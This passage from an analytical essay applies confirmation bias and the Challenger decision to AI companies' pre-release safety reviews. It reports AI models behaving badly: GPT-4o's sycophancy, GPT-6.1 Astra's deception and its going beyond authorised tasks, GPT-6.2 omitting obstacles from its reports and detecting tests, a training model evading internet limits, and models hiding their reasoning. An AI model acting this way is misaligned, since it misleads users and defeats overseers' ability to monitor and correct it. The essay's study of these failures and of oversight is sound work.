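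Gilovich, the psychologist who worked on the card puzzle with Dawson, has described a similar habit in individuals, who ask whether they *can* believe something they like but whether they *must* believe something they don't. A company can do the same through its procedures, even if everyone involved is fairly open-minded.

Still, objectors need to give some evidence. A company that had to disprove every possible danger would never release anything, and a reviewer who could stop a release with a vague worry would have a lot of power. Mulloy defended his questions as the normal way to test an engineering argument. But NASA tested the argument for delay much harder than the argument for launching, which is an example of asymmetric scrutiny in a group.

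### Bad news on its way up

The officials with the final say on Challenger didn't take part in the teleconference. According to the Commission, they didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F, or that its engineers still objected after their managers gave in. The Commission thought they would very probably have called off the launch if they had known all the facts, but it made that judgement after the accident, when the facts looked more alarming.

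The Commission found that much earlier, as the trouble with the joint grew, NASA had played it down in briefings and reports to management. After bad O-ring damage in 1985, Mulloy placed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for six launches in a row. The officials above him knew about neither. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center where he worked, describes how managers there rejected the engineers' call for a delay.

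Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one. Over the whole program, it lost two in 135 flights.

A warning can get lost without anyone hiding it. If it passes through four people, and each has an 80% chance of including the most worrying detail, that detail has only a 41% chance of reaching the leaders. Summaries also tend to drop qualifications. A tester writes that a model's behaviour "did not recur in ten runs", a manager shortens this to "did not recur", and the executive summary lists the issue as resolved, even though ten runs could easily have missed the behaviour.

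*On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (Rosen and Tesser, 1970) found that people are less willing to pass on bad news than good news, even when they did nothing to cause it. An executive therefore shouldn't take a lack of bad news as strong evidence that nothing is wrong.

Better communication might not have saved Challenger. NASA headquarters received a briefing on O-ring damage in August 1985, but the flights continued. The Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require repairs before the next flight. Leaders can hear a warning and still fail to act, particularly if it comes with a recommendation to carry on.

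### Dates and competitors

NASA had promised Congress and its customers a busy schedule. It flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and wanted to reach 24 a year by 1990. The Commission's report devoted a chapter, "Pressures on the System", to the strain this caused. NASA had already postponed the Challenger launch several times, and another delay would have affected later missions.

A fixed release date makes the timing of a concern matter as much as its content. Suppose a fault takes four weeks to fix. If someone reports it ten weeks before release, the company can fix it without changing the date. If someone reports it one week before, fixing it delays the release by three weeks. The danger is the same, but the second person will probably have to produce better evidence because they are asking for a delay.

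*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is a Stanford-led study based on interviews with technology company staff whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Some joined projects late, when a serious change would have meant a delay the product team didn't want. Managers also cared about numerical targets, and ethical problems were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that staff needed to get anything done.

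The interviews predate today's most capable models and many current safety procedures, and they covered concerns beyond dangerous behaviour. Frustrated people may also have been keener to talk. So the study is good evidence that late involvement happened, but not of how often it happens now.

Commercial roles can also lead people to accept a danger they fully understand. In a role-playing exercise that Armstrong describes in *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977), groups acted as the board of a drug company with a dangerous product. None of the 57 groups in the standard version agreed to withdraw the drug, and 79% took steps to stop others from removing it. In Armstrong's questionnaire about that decision, 97% of respondents called it irresponsible. The boards understood the evidence but thought their job was to protect the company's profits, so better tests would not have changed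 their minds.

Leaders facing competition can also argue that someone else will release a similar model anyway. This can be a fair point, because a delay prevents less harm if customers switch to an equally dangerous product. But the first company to release may be the one that made the biggest mistake. Suppose five companies have the same dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". The others may then treat the release as a reason to follow, although it is weak evidence that the model is safe.

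### Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA and Thiokol staff had gradually come to accept O-ring damage by following the rules, a process she calls the "normalization of deviance". After years of studying the Challenger records, she came to doubt that pressure explained the launch.

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. This surprised the engineers, whose design didn't allow for it. They investigated, decided that the ring could survive much worse, and recorded the risk as acceptable. Damage on later flights looked like something they had already explained. If it was a little worse than before, they studied it again and widened the limits. Thiokol's engineers took part in these decisions and often supplied the analysis behind them.

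That analysis included a claimed safety factor of three, because the damage went only a third of the way to the depth at which the ring would fail. Feynman thought this was absurd. If a bridge is supposed to carry a truck without damage, and a beam cracks a third of the way through when the truck crosses, the bridge has no safety factor, and the crack means that the engineers don't understand the bridge.

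Vaughan argues that the final teleconference also followed normal practice. NASA expected engineers to support a recommendation with numbers, and Thiokol's case against launching was weak by that standard. One of the NASA managers also said he would not launch if Thiokol advised against it. In her view, the managers believed the joint was an acceptable risk and handled a poor argument as they always did.

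Vaughan's explanation is convincing about the years before the accident, when staff accepted damage on flight after flight without a crisis. It is less convincing about the night before the accident, when Thiokol's managers dropped their engineers' firm recommendation within half an hour of hearing that their customer disliked it. The two explanations can both be right, since Vaughan accepts that tight budgets and schedules had shaped what NASA staff regarded as normal.

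Developers' standards can slip in the same way from one model to the next. If reviewers accept each new model that misbehaves up to 20% more often than the last, the tenth new model could misbehave about six times as often as the original, even though each review would look reasonable on its own. Comparing every model with the original limit would solve this, but removing the deadline wouldn't.

A company could find out which problem it has from its own records. If pressure is the main cause, severity ratings for similar concerns should fall as a launch gets closer. If normalization is the main cause, they should fall from one model to the next, regardless of how much time reviewers have.

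### What protects people who speak up

Boisjoly objected openly, but many employees don't. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 34 recalled at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Many also thought that speaking up wouldn't change anything.

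Some employees stay silent even when nobody has threatened them. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) found that people pick up unspoken rules about work, such as never embarrassing the boss in public. Another common rule is that you need solid data or a solution before you mention a problem. A tester who follows this rule may never report a half-understood result to the review, even though no manager has asked for proof.

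A low number of reported problems is therefore hard to interpret. In a 1990s study of hospital teams, Edmondson found that the better-led ones reported more medication errors, apparently because their nurses felt safer admitting them. A project team may have no open safety issues because its model is sound or because its staff are afraid to report problems.

AI companies have sometimes made it financially risky for staff to speak up. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. In June 2024, a group of current and former AI company staff pointed out in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

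California has since partly closed that gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger, even if no one has broken the law. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone with authority inside the company. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a problem monthly updates, and brief their directors and officers every quarter. This lets employees bypass managers who might otherwise filter out their reports.

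Under the law, an employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report.

However, the law protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to find a problem may not qualify. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the law defines roughly as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model switching off its log would rarely meet that test by itself. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly when they report a breach of the law. European Union whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

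These laws may persuade more people to report what they know, though it is too early to tell. They don't require leaders to agree with a report or delay a release because of it. The Thiokol engineers told their managers what they feared, and the managers still recommended the launch.

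## What have reviews of AI models shown?

AI companies rarely publish the arguments their staff have during pre-release reviews, so outsiders know only a few cases in detail. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model despite some testers' unease and withdrew it within days. In February 2026 Anthropic cleared a model based largely on a staff survey that had several faults. In September 2026 OpenAI held a model back. The companies have said what they did and partly explained why. Any claim that confirmation bias affected their decisions is an inference, and each case has at least one other plausible explanation.

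### GPT-4o

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of helping them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect people's mental health and make them too dependent on the model. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

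The update combined many small changes. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to give answers that score well. OpenAI's early view was that each change had looked useful by itself, but that together they weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy.

Most of the evidence before launch was favourable. The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other people's, and this group seemed to like it. But experienced staff also talk to each new model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly raised sycophancy during this testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Those who thought the model felt off were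 more concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

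Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the vibe checks. The A/B test was weak evidence about whether the model flattered people. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and its A/B tests also measure those ratings, among other reactions. A model that flatters people should do well on both.

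A good A/B test result could have been a reason to worry. Suppose reviewers had started with a 10% chance that the update was badly sycophantic, and that testers were four times as likely to feel uneasy about a badly sycophantic update as about a sound one. The testers' unease would raise the estimate to about 31%. Suppose also that 90% of sycophantic updates would please users in an A/B test, compared with 60% of sound ones. A good result would then be 1.5 times as likely from a sycophantic update, so it should raise the estimate again, to 40%. These figures are invented, and an A/B test is still a good way to find out if a model has become less useful. But OpenAI was treating users' approval as an answer to the testers' concerns, and it could only have been one if sycophantic updates were less popular than sound ones.

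This could be confirmation bias, since OpenAI gave a lot of weight to welcome evidence and little to unwelcome evidence. It also described its choice as whether the testers had given it enough reason to stop, which put the burden of proof on them, much as NASA had put it on the Thiokol engineers. However, a company that always trusts numbers over impressions would have made the same decision without any bias towards launching. An update that testers liked but users in an A/B test didn't could help distinguish the two explanations. If OpenAI had launched that update on the testers' word, that would suggest its reviewers were siding with whatever evidence favoured a launch. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published such a case.

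Hindsight can also make the testers' unease look like a clearer warning than it was. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it didn't say how many testers had doubts about this one or how often they had had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about every update, their doubts about this one were weak evidence of a problem.

Part of the failure came from gaps in the launch process, not from how anyone weighed the evidence. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but that process had no test for it. OpenAI's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, wasn't yet part of the process either. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but it used those tests more to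 track progress than to block a launch. So a reviewer who shared the testers' unease had no measurement of sycophancy to cite and no clear rule that it was serious enough to block a launch.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests, planned to let some volunteers try certain models early, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing in the final decision. These changes make it easier for a tester's vague worry to affect the decision before launch, but they leave open how strong the worry has to be, and the same people still decide.

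### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

The GPT-4o reviewers had plenty of favourable test results, but Anthropic had few when it checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 could take over the work of its own researchers. A model that could do so might speed up AI development beyond people's ability to keep it safe. lifearchitect (2026), in *The Memo*, quotes the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks), which says that Opus 4.6 had "saturated" most of the automated evaluations. Its scores were too high to help rule out a dangerous level of ability.

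Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers its models pose, argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic based this mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. It argued that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was therefore very low.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, saw the survey questions and examined the argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the most important question, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered a 45% chance as well as a one-in-a-thousand chance. If all 16 people had put the chance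 at 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model would reach the threshold.

The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards a reassuring answer. Anthropic called it the "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the level in its safety policy that it was trying to rule in or out, and told staff at the start that their answers would be one of the main inputs to that decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR saw nothing improper in telling people the survey's purpose, but thought the title and opening could make them somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the level out.

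Five of the 16 didn't choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic sent them direct messages asking what they had meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't question the 11 whose answers implied less risk. Because of this asymmetric scrutiny, corrections could only make the model look less capable. If one person in five misreads a question like this, whichever answer they give, about two of the 11 would also have misread it without anyone finding out.

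Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it makes the answer missing rather than negative. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant problem with the evidence. It suggested that a more accurate summary would have been that one person didn't directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

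Even a perfect survey of 16 people would have left a lot of doubt. If one in ten of the company's researchers thought the model could do the job, a random sample of that size would include none of them about 19% of the time. METR also doubted that people can judge this well, because its own experiments had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers from software developers about how AI affects their work. In the system card, estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. People who disagree that widely about how much a model already helps them probably can't forecast its abilities three months ahead with much precision.

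The reasoning also had a gap. Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully replace a researcher, but METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do that. For example, models might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. A survey could therefore be right that the model couldn't replace a researcher and still miss a large speed-up.

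METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. By the time METR finished its review, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it was substantially automating a dangerous field of research, and METR had tested the model itself. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other evidence that pointed to lower risk. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, on the same model, had warned that a small staff survey wouldn't reliably catch worrying new abilities.

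The wording, the selective follow-up and the missing answer are all documented. One could infer from them that Anthropic's staff bent the survey towards the answer they expected, but METR didn't. It had no reason to think that the follow-up messages had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. Checking answers that look odd is also sensible, and the five people may really have misunderstood. Anthropic doesn't seem to have concealed what happened, either. It disclosed in the system card that five people had first answered differently, and told METR about the one who never answered. It also let METR's reviews be published without redactions, though it could have vetoed them.

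Bias is plausible because every flaw pointed the same way. The broad bottom answer, the wording, the one-sided follow-up and the miscount all made the model look less capable or the evidence look stronger, whereas careless mistakes should point both ways. This argument isn't conclusive, because METR was checking a reassuring claim and had more reason to notice flaws that favoured it. But the pattern fits Nickerson's description of people who build a one-sided case without noticing, and the individual flaws were mostly small. METR rated the title, the follow-up and the sample size as minor issues.

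METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an answer such as "Very unlikely" for a chance below 1% or a space for people to write in a percentage. It also expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about what participants believed. None of this would have been hard to do the first time, which suggests that nobody with enough influence over the survey was trying to find out how it could go wrong.

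### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on keeping to its authorised task and telling users what it had done.

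After GPT-4o, OpenAI had promised to treat behaviour problems like these as grounds for blocking a launch. They were also easier to act on than a tester's feeling that something was off, because the tests compared the new model with the old one. A team that wants to launch would find it harder to explain away a measured increase in deception.

Scrapping the release a day before its annual developer conference was inconvenient for OpenAI, but September 2026 was also an unusually bad time to take a risk. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 20 September, a model in training had got around the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just endorsed calls for slower AI development. Another incident would have been very embarrassing.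 OpenAI also had other new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that it had launched two more GPT-6 models the week before.

The case shows that a company's own review can stop a release, but it is weaker evidence about whether the same review would have done so in a quieter month. Jain also didn't say publicly how far the model had fallen short, or whether anyone at OpenAI had argued for releasing it. If the model was far below the standard, the decision was easy and therefore a poor test of whether the reviewers were biased.

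OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved the earlier version and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), days before its main rival, Anthropic, was due to list on the stock market. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, summarizes the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to that summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

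GPT-6.2's habit of leaving out obstacles sounds close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. OpenAI may not have lowered its standard, since GPT-6.2 may be much more honest than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6. A company can reasonably accept a small decline in one area if the rest of the model is sound. But accepting small declines is also how standards slip over time, as in Vaughan's account of the shuttle. If OpenAI compares its next model with GPT-6.2, leaving out obstacles will count as normal.

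The test results may also be less reassuring than they look. The card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, the ability to detect that it is being tested. thezvi argues that if scores only hold steady while models get better at detecting tests, things are getting worse. Take the earlier example of a test that a faulty model passes 20% of the time and a sound one 90%. A pass is 4.5 times as likely from a sound model, and lowers a 10% chance of a fault to about 2%. If a faulty model detects the test half the time and always passes when it does, its overall pass rate rises to 60%. A pass is then only 1.5 times as likely from a sound model, and lowers the chance of a fault only to about 7%. A reviewer who wants to release the model has a reason to keep treating a pass as equally strong evidence of safety.

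The day after the release, OpenAI set out its new safety requirements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, OpenAI has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. OpenAI expects this to slow its releases but give it more confidence in them.

Asking for the evidence during training could reveal faults while there is still time to fix them without delaying a launch. But "stronger evidence" is a matter of judgement, and a project team that wants to finish training has a reason to judge the evidence strong enough.

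Other requirements limit the damage if reviewers make a mistake. OpenAI no longer connects the training environments of its most advanced models to the live internet. It halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after the incident on 20 September, and has since built a system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This monitoring may also help the reviews, because it records what models do whether or not a member of the project team decides to report it.

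### The concerns nobody hears about

These three cases became public for different reasons. Millions of people used the sycophantic GPT-4o, so OpenAI had to explain it. The survey's flaws came out because Anthropic let METR examine its evidence. OpenAI had to account for GPT-6.1 because people were expecting a new model. If reviewers dismiss a concern raised by staff and nothing goes wrong, the company has no reason to tell anyone.

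It is nearly impossible to judge from public cases how often reviewers are wrong. For example, a company's reviewers might dismiss 150 concerns in a year. If five of the concerns were justified, and two of those led to failures that made the news, newspaper readers would know of two dismissals, both mistaken, although the reviewers had been right 97% of the time. If 50 of the concerns were justified, and the other 48 did harm that nobody traced back to the model, readers would see the same two failures, but the reviewers would have been right only 67% of the time.

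Concerns that a company acts on are also hard to count. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a success if the model would have caused serious harm, but it delayed OpenAI by a few weeks needlessly if the model would have been harmless. Nobody can observe which is true, because OpenAI did not release the model.

| | The concern was justified | The concern was mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| **The company dismissed it** | Public if the harm is visible and someone traces it to the model | Almost never public |
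| **The company acted on it** | Sometimes public as a delay, but nobody sees the harm avoided | Looks the same from outside as a justified delay |

It would be a mistake to conclude from the GPT-4o case that companies ignore their testers, or from GPT-6.1 that reviews work, because each conclusion considers only one kind of outcome, like the discussion of only those shuttle flights with damaged O-rings. A fair estimate of how well reviews work would need a list of every concern that staff raised, what the company decided about each, and what came to light later. Companies could keep such a list, though it would still omit anything that staff were too discouraged to report.

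### Staff who doubt the unreleased models

Reports written before a concern is resolved are useful because hindsight can't bias them. In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought researchers could still find a solution, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

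Their doubts came from two technical problems. First, reinforcement learning makes models more capable, but it also makes them better at cheating to get a high score, including by getting around safety restrictions. Second, researchers have long checked models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, but the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it. If that is right, some of the evidence reviewers have relied on is becoming less trustworthy just as the models become more dangerous.

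The same sources, employees who understood what releasing these models could mean, told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. We would expect to hear these concerns if warnings were being softened as they were passed up the company, or if leaders were discounting them. But we would also expect to hear them if leaders fully understood the warnings and judged the risk to be smaller.

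The report is better evidence that this disagreement exists than of how common it is. The two companies employ thousands of people, and those who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a journalist than those who aren't. The sources were anonymous. Safety staff can also be too sure of their own theories, like the psychologists who overlooked evidence that a patient wasn't faking. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, points out that outsiders can't check claims about models the companies haven't released.

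California's attorney general made a similar accusation in November 2026, when the state sued OpenAI, claiming that the company's culture put growth and fast development ahead of safety. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit presents one side's case, so this adds little to the evidence about bias until a court has examined it. The case could add a great deal if it makes internal reviews public, including those in which reviewers set a concern aside.

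OpenAI replied to Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for superintelligent AI* reports that the company also argued for industry-wide limits by pointing to the competitive disadvantage of its September pause. Its executives were describing one of the pressures their employees fear, but a company that took the danger seriously would also want a rule that bound its competitors.

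Anthropic told Mills that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It rejected the idea that companies should just stop releasing their best models, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping a model internal would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it would also give reviewers less evidence of their mistakes. OpenAI learned about GPT-4o's sycophancy within two days because so many people were using the model. If a company uses a model only internally, its staff have to find the faults themselves, and some of those staff had already decided that the model was fine.

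## Which ways of handling evidence reduce the bias?

A project team can do a good deal to reduce its own bias before anyone from outside gets involved. Biased reviewers usually think they are already fair, so the easiest method, telling them to be fair, is unlikely to help much.

### Considering the opposite

In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston repeated the capital punishment experiment with two new instructions. They asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They asked others to consider at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Asking students to be objective did little to reduce their tendency to favour the study that agreed with them, but asking them to consider the opposite result reduced it much more.

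The second instruction probably worked better because it gave people something to check. A student who thinks a study's sample is too small can't easily tell whether prejudice prompted the objection, but she can ask herself whether she would have objected if the same study had produced a result she liked.

When a team objects to a safety test, reviewers can ask whether it would have raised the same objection to the opposite result. This question works better for some objections than for others. A team that calls a test unrealistic should have said so whichever way the test came out. But it can be reasonable to object to a small number of runs only when they are all clean, because one confirmed incident in twelve runs proves that a model can misbehave, while twelve clean runs are weak evidence that it won't.

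The method relies on people answering an imaginary question honestly, and the students had no job or product at stake. Asking for too many alternatives can also backfire. In a 2002 study of hindsight, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten found it difficult, and the actual outcome seemed more inevitable to them than to those asked for two. A team may do better to look for one or two good alternative explanations than to list many weak ones.

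### Setting limits before the results

If a team sets its standards before it has any results, it doesn't need to imagine how it would have treated a different result. It can write down which behaviour counts as an incident, how many runs it will do, the most incidents it will accept and what it will do if the model exceeds that limit. It should also record any later change and the reason for it.

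Suppose a team plans to run 300 long programming jobs and must decide how many incidents of a model switching off its log should block the release. The table shows how often each of two possible limits would block a model that switches off its log in 1% of jobs and one that does so in 0.1%.

| Incidents that block release | Chance of blocking the 1% model | Chance of blocking the 0.1% model |
|---|---|---|
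| One or more | 95% | 26% |
| Three or more | 58% | 0.4% |

Either limit could be reasonable, depending on how harmful the behaviour is and how much a delay matters. A team has to weigh these if it chooses the limit before testing. Once it has seen two incidents, it knows which limit would let its model through and may choose that limit for that reason.

The best evidence for choosing measures before seeing the data comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials publicly beforehand. Other things may have changed between the two periods, but the drop is what we would expect if researchers had previously chosen their measures after seeing the data.

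Many AI developers already set some limits in advance. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe company policies that name dangerous capabilities and set thresholds above which the developer must add protections. A company can still choose a bad threshold, so the researchers want developers to explain why a model below it is safe enough. In their example, a risk is unacceptable if a model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. No practical number of test runs could measure such a small chance directly, so someone has to judge whether the tests show that the risk is below that limit, and bias can affect that judgement.

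A company can also ignore its own limits, as executives tended to do when they set their own stopping rules for new products. Nor can anyone set a limit for a behaviour they haven't thought of. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it reviewed the GPT-4o update, so a limit on test results could not have helped. A company could prepare for such cases with a default rule. For example, the rule could be that if two testers independently report the same new concern, the company will postpone the release until someone has measured it.

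### Blind analysis

Even with a fixed limit, the team has to decide which test runs count. Suppose the limit is 5%, and a model misbehaves in 12 of 200 runs, or 6%. Staff examine those 12 runs, find that three had a faulty set-up and exclude them. That leaves 9 incidents in 197 runs, or 4.6%, and the model passes. The staff had a good reason for each exclusion, but they looked for faults only where finding one would help the model pass. If a quarter of all the runs had the same fault, checking all 200 would have excluded 50, leaving 9 incidents in 150 runs, which is still 6%.

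Physicists guard against confirmation bias with blind analysis, which MacCoun and Perlmutter recommended to other scientists in a 2015 article in *Nature*. A colleague or a computer program hides or alters the results, for example by adding a secret number to every measurement or swapping the labels on two groups. The analysts then look for errors, decide which data to exclude and choose their calculations. Once they have settled these choices, they uncover the real results and report them, whatever they are.

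The physicist Richard Feynman gave an example of why this might be needed. Millikan's figure for the charge of the electron was slightly too low, and later physicists' figures rose gradually over the years instead of jumping to the right one. Feynman thought they had searched harder for mistakes when their figure was far above Millikan's than when it was close.

In a test of whether a model switches off its log, someone outside the project team could cut off each record just before the point where the model either does so or leaves the log on. The team would then have to decide which runs had a faulty set-up without knowing in which ones the model switched off the log. When the team compares a new model with an old one, the same person could hide which is which, although staff who know a model well might recognise its style.

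Physicists have also tested their own checks by secretly adding fake signals to their data. In 2010, a few people at LIGO, which looks for gravitational waves, planted one. Their colleagues found it, studied it for months and drafted a paper before learning that it was fake. A developer could similarly slip a model with a known fault into its review. Anthropic did something close to this in 2025. It trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams of researchers to work out what was wrong with it, and three of them succeeded.

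Blind analysis can't fix a test that uses the wrong prompts. It would also be reckless to hide an immediate danger from the people who could stop it, so someone else has to watch for emergencies while the results are hidden. The case for the method rests largely on its record in physics, where researchers don't have to worry that the thing they are measuring will detect the test and change its behaviour, as an AI model may.

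### Premortems

Fixed limits and blind analysis help with questions a team has already thought of, while a premortem helps it find the ones it has missed. In this method, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, a leader tells the team to imagine that its project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have covered them all, and the team uses the list to improve its plan. Because the exercise asks everyone to explain a failure, people can show their insight by raising problems that would normally make them seem disloyal.

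Barrett and colleagues recommend that people writing a safety case hold a premortem, in which they imagine that the case has turned out to be wrong and ask why.

In a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people came up with more reasons for an event if they were told that it had definitely happened. Advocates' frequent claim that premortems make people 30% better at identifying the causes of future failures comes from this study, but the researchers counted the reasons and didn't test whether they were right. In a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, students assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who held a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing its strengths and weaknesses. That is an improvement only if the plan deserved less confidence. A project team can expect a premortem to give it more worries,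 but it then has to find out which are justified.

### How a safety case can feed the bias

Developers may collect the results of this work in a safety case. Writing one can expose weak reasoning, because the writers have to state their assumptions and explain why the evidence is good enough. Buhl and colleagues also treat a system as unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the Thiokol engineers had to prove that a launch was dangerous.

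People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning. A developer who wants to show that a model can't carry out cyberattacks might, without meaning to, test it on tasks that are harder than the attacks themselves. The safety case would then look strong because the model failed those tasks.

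Safety cases can fail badly. In 2005, the UK Ministry of Defence and BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, finished a safety case for the Nimrod, a military surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had been the best opportunity to discover the danger. Most of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for over 30 years, and they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE handed over its part with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified.

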